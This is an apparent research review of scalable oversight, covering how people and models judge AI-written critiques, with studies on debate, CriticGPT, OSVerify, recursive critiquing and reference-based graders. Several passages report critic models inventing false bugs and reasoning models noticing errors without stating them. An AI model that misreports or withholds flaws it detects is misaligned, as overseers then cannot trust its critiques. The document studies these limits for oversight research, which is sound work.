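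A critic may also know that an answer is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose someone argues that a 600-digit number is prime. They divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims is false. Identifying a false claim is about as hard as factoring the number, because anyone who could do it reliably could split that range into smaller ones, find a false claim among those, and repeat until only a factor was left. Factoring a number of that size would take an ordinary computer far too long.

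*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) studies this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in debates between two models. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true. That may make the debate work, but the human judge no longer gets a critique that names the error. Ordinary code may have milder versions of the problem, since a complex bug can be spread over many lines.

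Whether a reader can check a critique depends on the subject. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses the term "witness" for evidence that proves an error and that a person can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. Counterexamples, failing test cases and algebra mistakes qualify. Critique A of the Python function also qualifies, since a reader can check it by appending one number and printing the lists. There is no such evidence for questions of taste. Saunders and colleagues add that answering some questions requires answering others that are just as hard. For example, judging a plan for climate change may require answers to difficult economic questions, which may depend on the effects of climate change.

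Even on easy material, their own labellers' agreement rate gives a reason to doubt that critiques are easier to judge than answers. When two labellers compared the same critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. This doesn't refute the argument, because ranking critiques by helpfulness is more subjective than checking whether one is true. But if critiques were much easier to judge in general, the labellers should have agreed more often.

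### What it means when no critique succeeds

One valid critique can show that an answer is wrong. If nobody finds one, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* concludes only that the answer "survived scrutiny, not that it is correct". For example, Hard2Verify's annotators marked 42 proofs correct at every step, but Nie and colleagues later found that five of them were invalid.

The probability that an answer is right if it survives critique depends on the critic's recall and on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose 10 proofs out of 100 are valid, the critic finds a checkable error in 80% of the invalid ones, and people never accept a false claim of error. The 10 valid proofs survive along with 18 invalid ones, so a surviving proof is more likely to be wrong than right.

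A real error also does not always invalidate an answer. Nie and colleagues reviewed 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found expert-confirmed mistakes in all of them, but the main conclusions held after revision. Someone judging a critique therefore has to decide both whether the error is real and whether it invalidates the answer. The second decision may require understanding much more of the answer.

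### Filtering answers when experts are scarce

AI models can now produce candidate proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and for hard problems most candidates are wrong. Nie and colleagues want to discard as many invalid solutions as possible before an expert sees them, while losing hardly any valid ones. They call this one-sided verification. They set a limit on the share of valid solutions rejected, such as 5%, and then maximise the share of invalid solutions rejected. For each valid solution that gets through, the expert reads on average

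1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

solutions, where p is the share of all candidates that are valid, T is the share of invalid ones rejected, and F is the share of valid ones rejected.

A critique can get a correct solution rejected if the checker accepts just one false claim of error. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of false claims, and a critic makes ten about a valid proof. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A more thorough critic would raise this chance by making more false claims.

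Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, therefore separates proposing errors from checking them. A proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter. For each proposed error, a validator sees the problem and the full solution and judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the share of "serious" votes for its worst error, and OSVerify rejects solutions that score above a chosen threshold.

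OSVerify was compared with whole-solution voting, in which the same model judged each whole solution 16 times. On 94 solutions to research-level problems, with the limit at 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions and whole-solution voting rejected 36%. If one candidate in 20 were valid, an expert would read about nine solutions for each valid one instead of about 14. Across three benchmarks, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions to review, or 57% fewer when the validator had extra training. More computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since OSVerify also did better when both methods were given the same amount.

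These results use thresholds chosen on the test solutions, which overstates how well both methods work. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the thresholds using 100 other valid proofs, again aiming to reject 5% of valid proofs. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid competition proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no proofs.

Nie and colleagues also compared the two kinds of judgement directly. They measured how often the model gave a bad item a higher rejection score than a good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. This comparison is weaker evidence for the verification argument than the filtering results, because the two tests used different items and different standards. People had labelled the solutions, whereas another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were serious. Many of the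 false proposals may also have been easy to dismiss. In the filtering results, both methods were tested on the same solutions with the same labels. However, those results cover only models checking critiques, and people may not find it as easy.

### Can a model explain what it can detect?

Saunders and colleagues measured the step from noticing to stating by comparing a model in three roles. The model first writes two answers to the same question. Each role then has its own way of choosing one:

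- **Generator:** choose at random.
- **Discriminator:** choose the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critic:** have the model write one critique of each answer, ask a person how valid and severe the critiques are, and choose the answer with the less damaging one.

One way to score a role is to compare its choice with one of the two answers picked at random. The generator wins 50% of the time by definition. A perfect chooser would win 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win. The differences between the roles' scores are called the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. The most important gap here is between the discriminator and the critic. If the discriminator scores higher, the model can detect flaws that its critiques do not convey to a person.

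The discriminator did better than the critic on summaries, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. The discriminator also did better on the logical formulas, but the critic did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk as models grew, but on reading comprehension the trend was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that critiques were catching up in general.

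It is hard to tell how much unstated knowledge the gap reflects. A discriminator can do well without detecting any particular flaw, for instance by recognising the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. The critic, on the other hand, has help from a person who discards its bad critiques. The critic's choices improved when people saw eight critiques per answer, but they still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

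In a related test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones without human help. One method used the model's verdict on each summary, and the other used the helpfulness score the model gave to the best critique it could find. Sampling more critiques improved the second method, but it levelled off below the first. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over severe problems.

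McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, found that critics can also catch bugs that discriminators miss. They trained discriminators to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The team concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract what the model knows.

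This doesn't show that the gap has closed or reversed, because the team chose cases where the discriminator had failed and did not report how often it succeeded where critics failed. The critic could also make several claims about the code, while the discriminator gave a single probability. Producing a critique may help a model find the bug by letting it work through the problem as it writes.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, also sometimes notice errors without mentioning them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into that chain of thought. The models could silently recover and still give the right final answer, and their internal activations differed measurably from those in runs with correct reasoning. They almost never recovered from their own errors. The recovery rate was 1.9% for one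 small model on grade-school mathematics and below 1% in every other case. The difference is probably partly because a model's own errors occur on problems it finds hard, whereas researchers can insert errors into problems it would otherwise solve. Still, a critic's success on planted errors may be weak evidence that it will notice its own.

### Criticising critiques

If critiques become too hard to judge, people could judge critiques of those critiques instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level of critique is easier than the level below. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, and used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations.

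At the answer level, a participant answered a question and gave reasons. At the critique level, another participant read two such answers, assessed them and gave their own answer. At the next level, a participant read the two answers and two critiques of them, and again answered the question. Two of the tests had a further level. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average time for each level's own work:

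| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49%, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min | 67%, 14.2 min |
| Mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min | 94%, 14.1 min |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min | – |
| Figure puzzles | 65%, 16.7 min | 75%, 16.0 min | 80%, 15.0 min | – |
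| Civil service exam | 70%, 16.3 min | 84%, 15.5 min | 86%, 12.6 min | – |

Accuracy rose at every level, usually with no increase in time. But a participant at a higher level had more people's work to draw on. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing a critique of critiques with a majority vote among three critiques, which they count as taking similar total effort. The higher level's advantage shrank to between zero and four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64 on any test.

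The bigger problem is that participants never had to judge a critique on its own. At every level, they answered the original question with more material to read. The results show that people answer better after reading other people's reasoning, which is useful, but they don't show that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer. A direct test would ask some people to judge an answer and others to judge a critique of it, then compare their accuracy and speed.

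Wen and colleagues then replaced the lower levels with two models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, on harder mathematics and English questions. In the next table, the figure in brackets is the AI's accuracy at the level just below the participant's:

| Test and model | Alone | After AI answers | After AI critiques | After AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44%, 23.2 min | 53% (46%), 22.9 min | 56% (48%), 23.9 min | 55% (51%), 16.6 min |
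| Mathematics, 72B | 44%, 23.2 min | 69% (63%), 25.4 min | 70% (62%), 21.3 min | 66% (64%), 22.9 min |
| English, 7B | 34%, 22.4 min | 59% (52%), 17.6 min | 67% (62%), 18.1 min | 64% (65%), 16.5 min |
| English, 72B | 34%, 22.4 min | 67% (66%), 16.6 min | 64% (66%), 15.5 min | 72% (68%), 16.9 min |

Participants were more accurate than the AI at the previous level in 10 of the 12 comparisons, even though the models were better than the participants at answering alone. This is encouraging for oversight, though many of the margins were only a few questions. The results give little support to the idea that each level is easier than the last, because most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers at all, and accuracy fell at the highest level in three of the four rows.

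Models did worse when each criticised its own answers, and then its own critiques, with no people involved. Across several models and five sets of questions, critiques and higher-level critiques mostly brought little or no improvement in accuracy over the initial answers. Qwen2.5 14B did improve slightly at each level, from 32% to 36%, on mathematics questions that it often got wrong. However, choosing such questions makes the later levels look better than they should, because it favours questions where the model's first answers were unlucky.

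The same model mostly accepted the answers it read. It was right 98% of the time when both answers were correct and 1% of the time when both were wrong. When only one was correct, it had to judge the reasoning, and it was right 56% of the time. These were small models even for early 2025, and stronger ones may do better. But the design also let them repeat an answer without examining any particular error, which OSVerify's validator cannot do.

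## Human ratings of critiques, with and without a known fault

Several studies have asked people to rate critiques, which is the most direct way to find out whether a critique is good. But a sound rating depends on knowing what is wrong with the answer, and raters often have to work that out themselves. Raters in the CriticGPT study agreed with each other much more when they had a description of a known bug.

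### Helpful: yes or no

Saunders and colleagues used a simple yes-or-no rating. A labeller read a passage, a question about it and a model's summary, then marked whether each of 8 to 16 model-written critiques was valid and helpful. The labeller had no list of the summary's flaws to check against. Almost any true complaint could earn a "yes", so the researchers also had labellers mark which critiques were clearly and unambiguously helpful, to make sure that the model's ratings did not depend on nitpicks.

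The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often than InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions but not to do this task. It wrote them much less often than people did.

The comparison slightly favoured the human critics because it covered only answers in which a labeller had already found something to criticise. It left out answers whose flaws people had overlooked and a model might have caught. The human critiques were also not a very high standard. In another of the study's experiments, labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and then judged other labellers' critiques of those summaries. They considered only 73% of the unassisted critiques valid.

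Saunders and colleagues used the same label to see how critiques change as models improve. Five models each criticised their own summaries. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'. Even so, the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often, both across all summaries and across only those in which labellers had found a flaw themselves. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

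A rising share of "yes" labels is also ambiguous, because the critiques could have been better or just more convincing. Saunders and colleagues admit that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one, and a labeller with no record of the real flaws cannot easily tell them apart. Their four artificial tasks offer some reassurance, because a program judged those critiques and style could not affect the result. The trend on those tasks was similar but less clear.

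### A scale built on the verdict

Wang and colleagues, who trained Shepherd, wanted to know how good each critique was. They compared Shepherd with ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, and with two small open models called Alpaca and SelFee. The test had 352 examples, 300 of them from public datasets and the rest from recent Reddit posts. Raters saw the different models' critiques of an answer together and scored each from 1 to 7. For a wrong answer, the scores meant roughly this:

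| Score | What the critique does |
|---|---|
| 7 | Clearly identifies the most important errors and gives very practical suggestions |
| 6 | Calls the answer wrong and identifies the most important errors |
| 5 | Calls the answer wrong but misses the important errors |
| 4 | Gives the right verdict |
| 3 | Is vague about the verdict, or just answers the question itself |
| 2 | Gives the wrong verdict |
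| 1 | Is random text or repeats the answer |

Critique D of the Python function, which called the code wrong on the false grounds that lists cannot be multiplied, would get a 5. Critique A, which named the shared list, would get a 6 or 7. Naming the real error therefore raises the score by one or two points, while a wrong verdict lowers it by at least two. The scale has no penalty for a false claim if the verdict is right.

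Raters also chose the better of two critiques. Shepherd won about three-quarters of its comparisons with Alpaca, 60% of those with SelFee and 50% of those with ChatGPT. Its win rate against ChatGPT ranged from 38% on one public dataset to 66% on the Reddit posts. Each dataset had only about 50 examples, so some of this variation is chance. Shepherd's training data also included older Reddit replies, which may have given it an advantage on the newer ones.

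Shepherd got more 7s than ChatGPT but also more 2s. A critic with such uneven scores can be preferred as often as another and still be the worse choice for someone who cannot tell its good critiques from its bad ones. The paper's average scores are inconsistent (ChatGPT's overall average is higher than its average on any single dataset), so the comparisons are safer evidence.

Wang and colleagues call their raters both crowd workers and expert annotators, and acknowledge that having more of them would have improved the evaluation. The raters could search online, but that didn't always help. One answer attributed the smell of elderly people to a compound called nonenal, and a critique said the compound was nonanal, which could be a correction or a spelling mistake. According to the Wikipedia article that Wang and colleagues quote, one study suggested that a form of nonenal was the cause, while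 another failed to detect that compound and found more nonanal in older people. Without a reference fault, a rater has to take a side in this dispute or guess.

GPT-4 did worse when it used the same scale. It gave Alpaca's critiques an average of 4.7, which would mean most of their verdicts were right, whereas people gave most of them a 2. This may be partly because people saw the critiques side by side, while GPT-4 rated them one at a time. GPT-4 agreed more with people when it chose between two critiques.

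### Crowdworkers and a fixed format

*Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) made critiques easier to rate by giving them a common structure. The critic model is given a multiple-choice question, the correct option, and another model's choice and reasoning. It states the main flaw in the reasoning in one sentence and assigns it to one of eight categories, such as incorrect information or an answer that doesn't match the reasoning. It also suggests corrections and scores the reasoning from 0 to 5.

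Three crowdworkers rated each of 810 critiques from 0 (bad) to 3 (very good). Gu and colleagues left out a middle value so that raters had to decide whether a critique was acceptable (2 or 3). The critiques came from GPT-4 and two smaller models that the team had trained, all working on the same 270 questions.

| Critic | Rated 2 or 3 | Estimate for the full test set | Flaw category matches one that people marked |
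|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 81% |
| Digital Socrates 13B | 82% | 92% | 84% |
| Digital Socrates 7B | 75% | 89% | 84% |

The estimates in the middle column are higher because they include the 57% of the full test set where all three critics reported no flaw, and the team counted those critiques as good. Including them shrinks GPT-4's lead over the smallest critic from 17 percentage points to 7, so a critic's score can depend heavily on how many easy cases the test contains. The first column shows better whether critics can name errors.

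GPT-4's critiques had the highest ratings for overall quality, but another critic more often chose the same category of flaw as people did. The difference is only about eight questions out of 270, which could be chance. Gu and colleagues also suggest that the smaller critics learned the annotators' habits from their training data. And the categories are broad, so two critiques can both say that an answer contains incorrect information but disagree about which fact is wrong. Still, GPT-4 did not lead on this rough check of whether a critic found the right kind of flaw, so raters may have been rewarding its clearer writing or better suggestions.

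### Finding the error and explaining it

Kartac, Lango and Dusek (2025) avoided this ambiguity by having people rate the location of an error and its explanation separately. Their system, OpeNLGauge, marks passages of a text that contain errors and explains each one. One version is an ensemble in which five large open models look for errors and a sixth combines their results. The other is a small model trained on the ensemble's output. The study compared OpeNLGauge with an older system called TigerScore.

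Five expert annotators checked all three systems' work on 40 basketball reports generated from game statistics. For each error a system reported, they judged whether the marked passage really contained an error and whether the explanation was correct. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, covers only the passages that contained an error.

| System | Errors reported | Marked a passage with a real error | Explanation correct | Explanation correct when the passage had a real error |
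|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 366 | 83% | 63% | 72% |
| Small model | 308 | 72% | 39% | 49% |
| TigerScore | 65 | 32% | 38% | 38% |

When the small model marked a passage that contained a real error, its explanation was fully correct only about half the time. Of those 221 explanations, 60 were partly correct and 41 were wrong. So a critic can mark the right passage, as well as reach the right verdict, for the wrong reason. Scoring critics only on whether they mark the right passage will overestimate how well they understand the error.

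Kartac and colleagues describe their explanations as more than twice as accurate as those of earlier systems. The ratings support that for the marked passages, though partly because TigerScore often marked no passage at all. For the explanations themselves, the ratio is 63 to 38, or about 1.7. The percentages measure only precision, since annotators judged the errors each system reported and not the ones it missed. The counts give some idea of recall, because all three systems worked on the same 40 examples. The ensemble marked 303 passages with real errors, and TigerScore marked 21.

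Basketball statistics are easy to check, at least for experts. Raters do much worse when they have to search a long text for each detail. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked errors in short highlights based on longer descriptions. Only 24% passed an attention check that contained a very prominent invented detail. Experts then examined 20 annotations of each of three kinds of error and found that slightly over half of the marked passages had no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked details as errors when they could not quickly find them in the source. Such annotators would probably also accept a critic's false claim that a detail was made up.

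Another limit of human ratings, even when the raters are right, is that people can judge by reading whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its score.

A test of three models from OpeNLGauge's ensemble checked whether their scores depended on the errors they listed. The researchers edited those errors and had the models score the text again. One edit added an error of maximum severity that covered the whole text and was described as one that "completely compromises the quality of this text". Depending on the model and dataset, the score stayed the same in 29% to 81% of cases. Good explanations may therefore be a poor reason to trust a model's score,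 although a correct explanation is still useful for fixing the text.

### CriticGPT's rating form

Suppose two critiques describe the same buggy program. One correctly explains a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes two minor complaints, both true. A single score for quality forces the rater to decide how much a false claim should count against a real discovery, and two raters may decide differently. McAleese and colleagues used this example to explain why their contractors rated several qualities separately. The contractors answered six questions on scales from 1 to 7:

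| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the particular bug described to the rater? | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned them all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
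| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

On the first four questions, a 4 meant "I'm unsure", so the scores mostly record the rater's confidence. The contractors also explained their ratings in writing. More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the work, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks.

A fake problem here is a false claim. Because the wording is "at least one", a critique with one false claim and a critique with five can both get a 7. Longer critiques also do worse on this question even if each of their claims is just as reliable. If one claim in ten is false, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. The share of critiques with a false claim is therefore not the same as precision, and comparing it between a brief critic and a long-winded one can be misleading.

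One of the paper's sample critiques shows which questions are easy to answer. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir2`. CriticGPT pointed this out. It then objected that opening files in read-only mode ignored other possible uses and could create vulnerabilities, and that the error messages might reveal sensitive details.

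If the path check is the reference bug, the first question has an obvious answer. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems are harder. One rater might call the complaint about read-only mode a nitpick, while another might call it fake because reading a file is safer than letting users change it. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues, but the form has no separate question about severity.

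### Blind comparisons and Elo scores

Contractors rated four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers then compared the scores on each question, so a critique that got a 2 for comprehensiveness beat one that got a 1. A strict rater and a generous one may give very different scores and still agree on the winner. McAleese and colleagues report that ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across the whole dataset.

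To summarise many such comparisons, the researchers used Elo scores, which are best known from chess. Each critic gets a number R, and the numbers are chosen so that the following formula fits the observed wins as closely as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A tie counts as half a win for each side. Only differences between scores matter, so the researchers set the human critics' score to 0. If a critic is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The critic should then win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of its comparisons. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 300 gives 85%.

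The formula assumes that preferences are consistent. If critic A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. This is plausible if raters all want the same thing from a critique, but less plausible if some care most about finding bugs and others about avoiding false claims. In that case, one number cannot fully describe a critic, which is a good reason to report a separate score for each question.

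### Planted and natural bugs

The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. No contractor rated their own critique in the evaluation.

The study used two sets of buggy code. In one, contractors had planted the bugs. The other contained bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, in answers that an earlier rater had given a low score and a clear explanation for it. For both sets, raters saw a description of the bug.

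On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the human's more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 240 Elo points. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 62.8% of the time, a smaller lead of about 90 points. The paper's range for the second figure, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% confidence interval. The usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 58% to 67%, which is still above 50%.

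OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, also gives a figure of 63% on natural bugs, but this is how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's rather than to people's. If preferences are as consistent as the Elo formula assumes, the two figures imply that the contractors and ordinary ChatGPT were about equally good at criticising natural bugs. On planted bugs, raters preferred even ordinary ChatGPT's critiques to people's, so much of CriticGPT's lead over people there may not be due to its training to write critiques.

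The lead was probably so much smaller on natural bugs partly because people did better on them. A person had already caught every bug in that set, so none was beyond what a human rater could find. Contractors' critiques were more often comprehensive for natural bugs than for planted ones, and the natural bugs were less severe on average. The planted bugs were also designed to be subtle.

The other reason is that CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs. Without the search procedure that lengthened its critiques, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs, but ordinary ChatGPT had much more training. CriticGPT had better precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. So the training on planted bugs did carry over to natural ones, although not completely. The study doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

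Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques even though they contained many more nitpicks and false claims than the contractors' critiques. CriticGPT made fewer of both than ordinary ChatGPT, but the researchers still considered its rate of them quite high. A high preference rate is therefore not evidence that a critic is accurate. Raters seem to have accepted some invented problems in return for critiques that caught more of the real ones, and some users might not.

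### Longer critiques find more and invent more

The contractors made fewer comments than the models. McAleese and colleagues think this is the main reason the contractors caught fewer planted bugs, ahead of their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. Making fewer comments probably also helps explain why their critiques contained fewer false claims, since each comment could be wrong.

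This makes it hard to compare a brief critic with a long-winded one. Suppose the first finds half of the bugs and seldom invents any, while the second finds three-quarters and often invents them. They may be equally good at telling real bugs from imaginary ones and differ only in their threshold for reporting one. If so, the first could match the second by lowering its threshold.

McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by testing CriticGPT at several critique lengths and plotting how comprehensive its critiques were against how well they avoided nitpicks and false claims. The resulting curve shows how much of one a user gives up to gain more of the other. Writing longer critiques only moves a critic along the same curve, while a better critic has a better curve. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any setting of the model alone.

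Testing a critic at a single length doesn't show how length affects its results. A developer could raise its recall by making it write more, or lower its rate of false claims by making it write less, without improving its judgement. Comparisons between critics are most informative when they report both measures at several lengths, or at least at the same length for each critic.

### What raters could agree on

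McAleese and colleagues had several people rate the same critiques of planted bugs and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Raters agreed far more on whether a critique named the planted bug than on whether it contained a nitpick, made a false claim or missed a severe problem.

This is what one would expect from the work each question involves. A rater can check whether a critique identifies the reference bug by comparing it with a short description of the bug. To confirm that the critique missed no severe problem, the rater has to know every severe problem in the code. Showing that a claimed bug is fake can be harder still, because the rater has to understand why no input would cause it, whereas one failing input is enough to prove that a bug is real.

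Overall preference was also unreliable without a known bug. The researchers checked whether two people who had rated the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. The raters often disagreed on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug, but agreed much more often when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between questions, because the code changed as well as the information that raters had. Planted bugs are more severe, which may make it more obvious when a critique has missed one. Severity can't explain the differences between questions, because those came from the same critiques.

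*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* later found a similar result with a model as the rater. GPT-5 mini was much better at telling good critiques from bad when it could compare them with a human's critique. Matching a critique to a known error seems easier for both people and models than judging it from scratch.

Some ratings in the CriticGPT study are therefore more reliable than others. The finding that CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than people comes from the question on which raters agreed most. Raters agreed much less on the question behind the finding that it made more false claims, but that finding is probably still right, because random mistakes by raters would tend to shrink a difference between critics rather than create one. The actual rate of false claims is less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing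 invented problems. If raters also believed some of the invented problems in this study, the true rate was higher than the measured one.

### The price of a known fault

A reference bug makes ratings more reliable but narrows what they measure. People thought up the planted bugs and had already found the natural bugs in the study. A critic could therefore do well on both sets and still miss the errors that models make and people overlook, which are the ones for which critics would be most useful. The code was also short, with no multi-file projects.

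The contractors were not the best possible critics or raters, and McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform their models. Beating these contractors shows that a critic could improve on the people then producing OpenAI's training data, but not that it is better than an expert.

A rater who missed a bug because they didn't know a library may also be unable to tell whether a critic's claim about that library is true. In one sample critique, CriticGPT flags the name under which some encryption code imports a library and a step that the code skips. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the critique is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. A reader who has never used the library would have trouble telling which it is.

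Contractors also usually scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did in the comparisons that produced CriticGPT's training data, although they occasionally preferred one of the model's. This doesn't affect the comparisons between CriticGPT and people, since nobody rated their own work there. But the inflated scores helped train the reward model, so CriticGPT may have learned to imitate the contractors' style more than its quality justified.

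All the critics in these studies are now far behind the best models. Their rankings, including the 2022 critic's loss to people and CriticGPT's 62.8%, are mostly of historical interest, and a current model would probably do much better against the same contractors. The problems with rating don't depend on those models and may get worse as critics improve. Raters can most easily penalise obvious false claims, so training is likely to remove those first. The remaining ones will be harder to recognise, and raters already found it difficult to agree on the older critics' false claims.

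## Checking a critique against an expert's own explanation

Raters agree most when they only have to say whether a critique names an error they already know about. Once an expert has written down what is wrong with an answer, a model can compare any number of critiques with that explanation without the expert having to read them. Researchers call this model a judge, a meta-verifier or a meta-reward model, all of which are called a "grader" here. The grader's scores show how often critics reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, provided that the expert recorded the right errors and the grader can recognise them.

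### Matching claim by claim

The full method has four steps:

1. An expert reads the answer and writes down what is wrong with it and why.
2. A model splits both the expert's explanation and the critique into single claims.
3. The grader pairs each claim in the critique with a claim of the expert's if both describe the same error for the same reason.
4. Precision and recall follow from the share of claims on each side that found a partner, and F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

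In an invented example, a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and comes back the same way at 60 km/h, using 5 litres of fuel per 100 km. The question is how long each leg takes, what the average speed is and how much fuel the car uses. The answer reads: "The drive out takes 2 hours and the drive back takes half an hour. The average speed is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. The car uses 5 litres."

The expert records two errors. Averaging the two speeds is wrong because the car spends longer at the lower one, and the fuel figure is for 100 km when the car drives 120 km. The critique makes three claims:

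| Claim in the critique | True? | Partner in the expert's list |
|---|---|---|
| The average speed is wrong because the car spends more time at 30 km/h | Yes | First error |
| The drive back takes an hour, not half an hour | Yes | None |
| The drive out takes three hours | No | None |

One of the critique's three claims matches an error on the expert's list, so precision is 33%. The list has two errors, so recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.40. But the second claim identifies a real error that the expert overlooked. If the expert added it to the list, precision and recall would both be 67%, and F1 would rise to 0.67 without any change to the critique.

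Step 3 is hard because a critique can reject a wrong answer for a false reason. Suppose the critique had said that the average speed of 45 km/h is wrong because (30 + 60) / 2 is 40. That arithmetic is false, although 40 km/h is the car's true average speed. A grader that checks only whether the critique and the expert's explanation both reject 45 km/h would count them as a match.

Two projects from 2024 established the approach. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues) introduced MetaCritique, which splits critiques into small claims and calculates precision, recall and F1. Precision here is the share of the critique's claims that are true, whether or not the reference critique contains them. In the example, the claim about the drive back would therefore count in the critique's favour, and F1 would be 0.57. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that MetaCritique's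 scores match human judgements more closely than GPT-4's direct ratings of critiques do. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues), the second project, collected human-annotated critiques in nine domains for GPT-4 to use as references. It tests models on criticising one answer, comparing two, revising an answer and judging other critiques.

Later benchmarks mostly use a simpler version of this method, in which the grader checks whether the critique names the main error the expert identified. This measures a kind of recall but not precision.

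### Naming the error in long solutions

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws because most tests of oversight methods record only whether a judge reached the right verdict. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Experts wrote or checked descriptions of the errors in the flawed solutions.

The science set has 191 graduate-level questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. GPT-4 drafted the flawed ones. Specialists, most with PhDs, then rewrote most of the drafts so that the errors would fool a non-expert with internet access, and recorded the first wrong step. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 judged all the solutions and explained any errors they found. A Claude model checked whether each explanation named the recorded error.

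| Model | Verdict F1 | Flawed solutions rejected | Recorded error named | Named, as a share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 96% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 75% | 41% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 68% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 96% | 53% | 56% |

GPT-4o matched the two leaders on verdicts but named far fewer errors, partly because it rejected fewer flawed solutions and so had fewer chances to name an error. The last column, calculated from the study's percentages, roughly corrects for this difference. GPT-4o still trails the leaders there, so its explanations were also worse.

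Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the worst verdict score because it rejected 62% of the correct solutions, yet it named more errors than GPT-4o. When the two models rejected a flawed solution, they named the error about equally often, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's higher total seems to come from rejecting more solutions.

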